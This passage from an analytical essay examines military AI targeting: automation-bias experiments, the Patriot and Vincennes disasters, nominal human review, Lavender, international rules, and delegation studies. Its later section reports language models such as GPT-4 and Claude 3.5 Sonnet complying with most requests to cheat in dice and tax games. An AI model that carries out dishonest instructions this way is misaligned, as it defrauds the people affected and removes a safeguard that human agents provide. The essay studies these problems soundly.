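| Switched to wrong AI advice in easy rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last three rows count only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. In the harder rounds, a feature they needed was hidden. The second row covers rounds with both right and wrong advice, so it understates how common the error was. The last row is the better measure of automation bias because it includes only rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. By that measure, civilians abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in nearly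 one round in five, and cadets in about one in twelve. The cadets' figure rests on few mistakes, since they made only 20 in 516 rounds.

If anything, this understates the difference, because a person can switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one, and the cadets probably started with the right one more often. They had correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures, while the civilians had identified 52 per cent.

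The third row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is much less informative. They conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect. But the category seems to include people who agreed with the advice all along. An AI advised the civilians in about 45 per cent of their 7,020 rounds, and half of those, about 1,580, were easy. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so Kahn and colleagues appear not to have removed those in which the first answer already matched the advice. Someone who answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, but counting agreement as aversion is a bigger problem, and the row's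 45 per cent should not be taken as a rate of aversion.

Going by the rates in the paper's main text, the cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it had not (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The civilians' rates hardly changed with either factor. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing.

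Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives a reason for caution, because a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer mistakes once they took account of which group a person belonged to. Something else about the cadets may be responsible, such as their skill at the task, their selection into West Point or their other military training. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, so it could not show whether a cadet would miss an enemy aircraft because the system gave no warning.

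### Soldiers reviewing strikes

Telling two aircraft apart is a perceptual task with no lives at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a task closer to the work of an officer who approves strikes. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They compared the participants' decisions when the intelligence came from the system and when it came from human officers.

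Participants showed no automation bias. They were more willing to approve a strike recommended by human intelligence officers than one recommended by the system, especially when they expected heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

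"Aversion" may be too strong a word for this result. In the usual sense, it means rejecting a machine's advice even though that advice is better than the alternative, and a lower approval rate doesn't show that the advice was better. The law of war may require an officer to refuse a strike that would kill many civilians if the officer can't examine the recommendation behind it. The effect of the added detail is also ambiguous. The study found that it led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but approving more strikes is an improvement only if the extra strikes are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take a lot of effort to follow.

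Participants' vengefulness towards the enemy also raised approval rates, according to a reader's summary of the paper posted under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. An officer who wants revenge may approve a bad recommendation without particularly trusting the machine. To an observer, this would look like automation bias, but it is closer to misuse.

In an Australian experiment, the advice had no detectable effect. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote gun in 2024. The trainees watched filmed scenes in which a stranger carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone, appeared near friendly soldiers. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition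 software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. The trainees did need help, since in one set of clips they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves, but they had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise and the study could have missed a moderate effect.

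### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

People often cite two military disasters as examples of the opposite errors. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its operators accepted this classification and fired.

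The British inquiry supports this account but identifies several contributing faults. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the computer's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq actually had. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that a power failure was the suspected cause and that the equipment had seemed normal to the aircrew. The battery was also in "autonomous mode", which means it was operating apart from its headquarters, because of a problem with its communications suite. A person still decided to fire.

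The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause, but that no single cause was to blame and the battery had been following its rules for self-defence (Caplin, 2004). In April another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

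It seems a little unfair to call this a bias of the crew, because they had almost no other information and their army had taught them to do what they did. Several people had made the mistake more likely long before that night. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, arguing that if procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error belongs to the senior officers who wrote the procedures. The case doesn't look like misalignment either, since the computer applied the criteria its programmers had chosen.

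The other disaster happened in July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

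Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian transponder signal soon after take-off, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. But an operator had also picked up a military signal from a plane on the ground at the same airport, and wrongly matched it to the aircraft taking off. The officer in charge of air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both kinds of signal. He had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and Flight 655 was late.

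The crew also got the aircraft's movement wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain.

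The data on the ship were right in important respects, but the crew misread or misinterpreted them. Aegis supplied signals and measurements. In these accounts, it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such advice to overrule. The system's design may also have contributed to the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, responded to the inquiry by ordering changes to the displays that showed information about approaching targets. The case is poor evidence for algorithm aversion, but it does show that correct data don't guarantee a correct decision.

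Both crews believed that something was coming to kill them and fired, although one had accepted what the computer indicated and the other had misread it. Fear of being hit explains both outcomes at least as well as any attitude towards machines.

### What ten rounds leave out

People may follow or ignore a machine's advice depending on which choice protects them. This may also help explain why *Black Box Warfare* found reluctance where the Patriot case seems to show deference. Participants in the study could decline a strike they doubted without endangering themselves, whereas a Patriot crew that held fire risked being hit by a real missile within a minute. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, but a new one could easily do so by varying what happens to participants after they refuse a recommendation.

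A second difference is how much people can see for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the stranger directly, and the cadets in the easier rounds had a guide to the aircraft's features. An officer using a system like Maven usually works from data that the same software has filtered and ranked. If the recommendation and the evidence for it share an error, even a sceptical officer has little else to check them against. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest to that situation, so its finding deserves more weight than the others as evidence about a single strike decision.

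These experiments are less informative about people who have used a system for a long time, because the participants had no history with the one that advised them. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time, and nobody told participants after each of the ten rounds whether they had been right to follow it. Real operators may spend months with software that is nearly always correct, and Lyell and Coiera's review would lead us to expect the most bias under those conditions. Operators may also have too many targets to check each one. An army could study this by placing known false targets among the real recommendations, with any actual strike blocked, and counting how many false targets operators approve in the first week and in the sixth month.

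Reports from real operations do not settle the question either. Journalists reported that Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong about this, and that Lavender's use reflected levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators were carrying out a policy, and testing them for automation bias would not examine the commanders who set it.

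Training can evidently change how people treat a machine, but the direction of the change depends on what they are taught. Patriot crews learned to trust the system and fire early, while West Point tries to teach cadets to match their trust to how well a system performs. The second approach is clearly better, but it relies on honest and relevant test results. The cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested, a claim they could not check. The software that learned to recommend farm sheds had also passed its tests. A well-trained officer who saw those results would have had good reason to trust it, and would probably have approved the strike.

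## When is a human in the loop only in name?

Officially, that officer would have been in the loop, because the strike on the shed could not go ahead without a person's approval. But the approval was no safeguard, because nothing on the officer's screen gave a reason to refuse. This is nominal human control, in which the person who approves lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. One way to detect it is to ask whether the officer would have responded differently to a wrong recommendation than to a right one. If the officer would have approved both, the software and the people who set it up had already determined the outcome.

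### Five conditions for real control

A reviewer needs enough time to examine a recommendation, information from a source other than the software that made it, and some knowledge of how that software goes wrong. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and must not suffer for using it. If any one of these is missing, the reviewer may be in the loop only in name.

Time is the easiest condition to write into law. In 2026 ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might let an operator stop a drone that is plainly diving at a bus, so the rule is better than nothing for weapons that choose their own targets. It would not have helped the officer in the warehouse case, who needed to find out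 who had moved in since winter, which might have taken a phone call or a new reconnaissance flight. For software that only advises, such a low minimum could do harm if armies treated it as proof of a proper review.

More time helps little if a person can only look at the same evidence again. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threats in the way people walk may mark a civilian with an unusual gait as a threat if its training data included few people with disabilities. An analyst who also finds the walk suspicious is unlikely to notice the error.

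Shared errors can make an analyst's review much less useful. Suppose the software is wrong about one person in 20 and an analyst working alone is wrong about one in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one person in 200. If the analyst sees only what the software has filtered and repeats all of its errors, both will be wrong about one in 20, which is ten times as many.

ARI worries most about the third condition, understanding. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Developers train newer systems on examples, and these systems can fail without warning when conditions change. ARI says that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. It might still give confident answers, and an officer who knew only its score on the Houston test would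 have no reason to doubt them.

The contrast with older systems is somewhat overstated, however. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 used a rule-based computer whose rules were far too broad. Engineers could trace the error afterwards, but that didn't help a crew with a minute to decide. A reviewer needs practical knowledge of where the system tends to fail, for example that it confuses cranes with missile launchers. An army can teach this about either kind of system if somebody has collected examples of its failures.

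Armies normally give commanders the formal authority to reject a recommendation, but the person at the screen may be several ranks below them. In the invented case of the night-time buses, an approving officer could reject an individual vehicle but could not demand a second sensor or suspend the software. Operators may also stop thinking of recommendations as something they can reject. A Just Security article on military AI and civilian protection cites reports that Israeli operators often treated Lavender's output as though it were a human decision, which in an army is close to treating it as an order.

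Refusing also has to be safe for the person who refuses. If an officer turns down a strike on a real rocket launcher, the mistake may become clear within the hour, when the launcher fires on friendly troops, and everyone will know whose decision it was. An officer who approves a strike on a family may never learn of the mistake, because the assessment may wrongly record a destroyed weapons store. This pushes officers towards approval even if no superior threatens them, and the pressure is greater in a unit that counts its strikes but not its refusals.

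An army could check for nominal control by measuring how often reviewers reject recommendations. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who examines all of them and catches 60 per cent of the errors should reject about three in 100. This reviewer would have about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.97<sup>200</sup>) of approving 200 in a row, so an unbroken run of that length suggests that control is nominal.

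The audit requires a record of what the software recommended and what the officer did in response, and the US military may not always have one. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part.

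### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Critics often cite the speed of American targeting as evidence that nobody can be checking properly. The best-known figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the corps reached that point in 2022, two years after a first experiment that had not gone especially well. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for Maven.

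Much of the work of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell was moving data from one system to another, so the hundredfold fall in staff, to 20, overstates the fall in human attention to each target. Drew Cukor recalled that analysis took only 3 per cent of working time in the years before Maven. If the same was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 members did the analysis of about 60 full-time people, and 20 people who did nothing else would supply a third as much. That is still a large cut, and the data work may have been useful too, since a clerk who copies coordinates onto a map by hand may notice that they fall on a school.

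The second figure is from the war with Iran, where US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day. That is one target every 86 seconds, but teams can review different targets at the same time. Twenty reviewers working twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they had no other duties. In 14 minutes a person can look closely at a recent image, but probably can't get a new one.

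Planners have also usually prepared many of the targets for a war's first day long before it begins. They may have had weeks to review each one, and the danger is that the review is out of date by the time of the strike. The officer who approves the final list would need to know when someone last reviewed each target. Even an alarming strike rate does not show whether anyone had that information.

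### What happens to fifty errors

An invented example shows how a review can be genuine in some cases and nominal in most. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. The reviewers have time to examine 30 per cent, chosen at random, and catch 60 per cent of the errors they examine. They approve everything else. On average, the 50 errors divide as follows:

| What happens to the wrong recommendation | Number |
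|---|---|
| A reviewer examines it and catches the error | 9 |
| A reviewer examines it and misses the error | 6 |
| Nobody examines it | 35 |

So 41 wrong strikes go ahead. In general, the number of wrong strikes is *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*), where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the error rate, *r* the share examined and *c* the share of examined errors that reviewers catch. Here that is 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6). If the reviewers examined every case just as carefully, they would catch 30 of the 50 errors, and 20 wrong strikes would go ahead.

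Each of the 41 strikes required both a machine error and a human omission, so either perfect software or perfect reviewers would have prevented all of them. The strikes therefore can't be divided into those that were the machine's fault and those that were the reviewers'. If we credited each with the strikes it could have prevented, the total would be 82, twice the actual number. Any split, such as half each, is a convention for sharing blame and doesn't follow from the numbers.

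We can still calculate what a given change would achieve. Examining every case would prevent 21 wrong strikes. Halving the software's error rate would prevent about as many, and doing both would leave ten. If an examination takes ten minutes, the extra 700 would take about 117 hours. That is roughly five and a half hours for each wrong strike prevented, which few commanders would openly call too much.

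The six errors that reviewers examined and missed may reflect carelessness, or evidence too poor for anyone to see the problem. Nobody examined the other 35, because whoever decided how many reviewers to employ and how fast the list should move made it certain that most recommendations would get no scrutiny. All 41 strikes could still be mistakes in the ordinary sense, with no malicious officer and no system pursuing the wrong aim. If the errors came from old records, the software did what its makers intended with the data it had.

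Reviewers can catch many more errors if they start with the recommendations in which the software has low confidence, instead of checking a random 30 per cent. If 40 of the 50 errors fall in the low-confidence group, the reviewers will catch 24 of them, and the number of wrong strikes falls from 41 to 26. This works well for blurred images, but it would not have helped with the warehouse or the farm shed, because the software had no basis for giving the old record a low score and it gave the shed a high one.

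### Lavender and the Gospel

The most disputed real case concerns two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had reportedly approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check it was a man.

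Such a check can catch an error only if the wrongly marked person is a woman. According to the investigation, Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. The check would have missed most of the men among them.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition and the army's own rules. If so, the analysts had the independent information that the officers in the investigation said was missing. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records of how long each review took and how many targets the analysts rejected.

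Kahn and colleagues think the confidence level commanders accepted mattered more than the operators' haste. This conflicts less with +972's account than it might seem, because Abraham's sources also said that the number of targets depended on how high a score the army required, and that this requirement changed over time.

A change in the required score can matter far more than anything an operator does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above 90 out of 100 and 5 per cent of them are civilians. Another 20,000 score between 70 and 90, and 20 per cent of them are civilians. If commanders lower the required score from 90 to 70, the number of civilians on the list rises from 500 to 4,500, even though the software is the same and the operators are as careful as before.

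A shortage of staff is not a convincing excuse for very short reviews. Fifty officers working ten hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 names and finish in 37 days. A commander who wanted the list sooner would have to accept less scrutiny. Whether that makes the commander reckless depends partly on what the commander knew about the error rate, which the sample described by +972's sources would have put at about one in ten.

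### The case that commanders still decide

US commanders reject the idea that software has taken over. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told the same outlet that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting" the kill chain and "controlling" it.

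Past mistakes also support the military's case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both mistakes the US military made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Returning to 2,000 people and hand-copied coordinates would therefore not guarantee real control. Software that checked every target against an up-to-date list of hospitals might well save more lives than adding more tired analysts.

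But Cooper's assurance is about who gives the final approval, and a human can give it every time and still have only nominal control. In the example of the fifty errors, people approved 991 of the 1,000 recommendations, 700 of them without looking. By Deptula's own distinction, the AI supported the decision in the 300 cases that a reviewer examined and came close to controlling it in the other 700.

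Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security and can even cause accidents. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from a carrier by catapult, for example, the pilot is supposed to keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than a person can. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn would rather militaries rely on testing, training and better-designed procedures than on a general rule requiring human control.

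This is right about catapults, but catapult launches are unusually easy to test. The Navy has done a great many, and everyone on deck can see at once when one fails. An army may learn only months later that a building it hit was full of families, or may never learn it. Without a reliable count of the system's errors, nobody can show that it deserves the trust pilots place in the flight computer. If we rely on testing, as Kahn prefers, honest investigation of past strikes becomes even more important, because it supplies the data.

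Members of Congress heard the opposing case on 16 September 2026, at a hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not vote on bills. Witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission asked them to consider, among other things, the loss of "meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

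Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing came about six months after a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab made AI targeting a political issue in Washington.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The officers describe who has authority, while the witnesses doubt that this person can use it well. Both claims could be true, because a commander may hold the legal power to stop any strike and still have no practical way of telling which of the day's 340 strikes to stop.

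### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", dates from 2012, and its last known revision was in January 2023. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, it also requires those who authorise or operate the weapons it covers to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

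The directive's future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That may overstate the memo's effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a separate memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, an order that would have made less sense if the requirement had already gone.

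The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed in early September, but it does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect soldiers and civilians if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon must also review the directive every year to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. Neither provision would give an officer reviewing a strike more time or better information. Accountability might even make things worse for officers who have no means to check the strikes they answer for.

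The Senate's annual defense bill would write the human-judgment requirement into law but does not specify what that judgment should consist of, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. The reporting rule could be more useful than the judgment requirement because it would produce some of the missing evidence about errors.

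The broadest international agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed. It is not legally binding. Unlike the directive, it covers military AI in general, including software that only advises. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias. This training addresses understanding, one of the five conditions, but the declaration does not set a minimum time for review, require a second source or protect an officer who refuses.

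United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that lets any member block a decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft prepared by a group of government experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At a meeting in early 2026, some participants complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. All three qualities would help a reviewer understand a system.

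The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. But governments did not agree on what the report's references to human control meant. Turkey said for the record that these references created no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

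| Rule | Binding? | Covers software that only advises? | Standard for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | On the Pentagon | Very little | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Appropriate care, and training against automation bias |
| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | No | No | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

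None of these standards defines an adequate review. They don't specify how long an officer should look at a recommendation, what to compare it with or when to refuse it. There is a good reason for this vagueness. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds, while the planners of a strike on a warehouse may have days, so no single review time would suit both.

Rules could differ by task. For a planned strike on a building, an army could require an image taken within a set period, such as the past 48 hours, and a check by someone who had not seen the software's score. An inspector could verify the image's age, but could not verify that a level of judgment was "appropriate" without first deciding what that means.

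In November 2026 the members of the convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

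Even a strong accord might not apply to the warehouse strike, because an officer approved it and the experts' December draft concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. Governments have discussed advisory software separately, in informal UN exchanges on military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for a round of these in June 2026, described how armed forces were bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including choosing targets and weighing likely civilian casualties. Officers who approve strikes like the one on the warehouse still have no international standard for how carefully to check them.

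## What happens when a vague instruction meets a compliant system?

An officer's check comes near the end of a process that began when somebody gave the software a goal. It may be precise, such as listing every vehicle of one type on a certain road overnight, or vague, such as stopping the rocket fire from a valley by Friday. A commander who gives the vague order may want nothing improper. But if the software meets the deadline by counting farm lorries as rocket launchers, the commander gets credit for the results without having told anyone to bomb farmers. Some people may find this attractive, so being able to set a vague goal can change what they ask for as well as what the system does. Psychologists have tested this with dice and small sums of money.

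### Three ways to instruct a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard task from research on honesty. Participants see a die roll on a screen and report the result. They earn as many cents as the number they report, and nothing stops them from reporting a higher number than they saw. Everyone in the study saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so a participant earned 35 cents by reporting honestly and 60 cents by reporting ten sixes.

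In the first experiment, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** the participant states which number the program should report for each possible roll. A cheat has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1.
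- **Training data:** the participant chooses one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One is honest, one cheats now and then, and one always reports a 6.
- **A goal:** the participant sets a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | About 75% |
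| A program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program with a goal the participant set | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without having to state it, which explains why the dial produced more cheating than the rules. It does not explain why a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, when only one in twenty people cheated in their own reports. The researchers had not expected this result. Perhaps people find it easier to lie when something else delivers the lie, even if they wrote it.

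Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have produced an honesty rate of about 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent observed. But random settings would also have put only 14 per cent of people at full profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as they could, which is at least a quarter of everyone who used the dial. The main results also held when the researchers measured the reported rolls and when they changed the dial's labels. The effect seems real, although some people who chose a middle position may not have thought of it as lying.

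Delegation to humans can have a similar effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people chose someone else to decide how much to donate, and tended to choose whoever would give least. But the paper itself found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged people to act for the common good in a game where a group faces a shared risk. So delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and the effect may depend on whether they gain by cheating or by cooperating.

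### How often people and machines agreed to cheat

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans. Giving the instructions to a machine was therefore not enough to make people much more dishonest. The dial and the training data had a larger effect because people could use them to cheat without saying so.

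Ordinary language can be vague too. One participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025).

Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They earned a bonus for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They also repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35 per cent of the income they declared. The table uses the Max Planck Institute's figures for requests to cheat as much as possible.

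| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

If 100 people ask for the biggest possible lie about dice rolls, human agents will refuse or water down 58 of the requests, while GPT-4 will do so for only seven. Human subordinates thus provide a safeguard that nobody has to design, and an organisation that replaces them with software may lose that safeguard without noticing.

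Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also each obeyed 98 per cent of the requests to cheat on the dice, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. Adding a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on any model except GPT-4. The warning that worked best was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction. A headquarters could attach such a ban to every order automatically, but somebody would first have to foresee the particular shortcut. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may comply more or less often.

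### From dice to lethal force

Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the different methods at random, so their experiments are good evidence about the effect of an interface. An army that buys targeting software makes a similar choice when it decides whether commanders will write down what counts as a target or set a slider between caution and the number of targets. The required score that Israeli commanders reportedly raised and lowered for Lavender works much like a slider. The experiments suggest that some people will use a control like that to accept things they would not put in writing.

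The die-game results don't show how many commanders would do so. A cheat in the game gained at most 25 cents, and a commander trying to protect soldiers from rockets has a much stronger motive. But commanders have legal advisers and training and face the threat of prosecution, and most people find it harder to kill a stranger than to lie about a die. Unlike a false report of a die roll, which is always false, an attack that kills civilians may be lawful or unlawful depending on facts the commander has to judge.

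It also doesn't make sense to apply the 93 per cent figure to requests for unlawful strikes. GPT-4 complied much less often in the tax game, where a charity lost money, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that the familiar rules about tax made the models more cautious. Developers also train models to refuse to help with violence. A military model's behaviour would depend on its training and on any restrictions that the developer or the army had removed.

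A commander may give a vague order because they want wrongdoing or because they haven't thought about it. If the commander in the valley hoped the software would stop distinguishing lorries from launchers, the strikes were misuse, even though the commander never said so in a message. The strikes were not misuse if the commander assumed the software would be careful. Courts and philosophers disagree about how much blame a vague order deserves, but an investigator can at least ask why the commander chose a slider when a written rule was available.

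### When the user misjudges the system

Many people give vague instructions in good faith because they expect the system to fill the gaps as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested that expectation with 300 Americans. Participants made choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. When they had 100 tokens to share with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49.

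The average prediction was much closer to the human choice than to the machine's in all nine problems where the researchers could compare them. People also projected their own tastes onto the model, so generous participants expected it to be more generous than stingy ones did. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict the model's choices any better.

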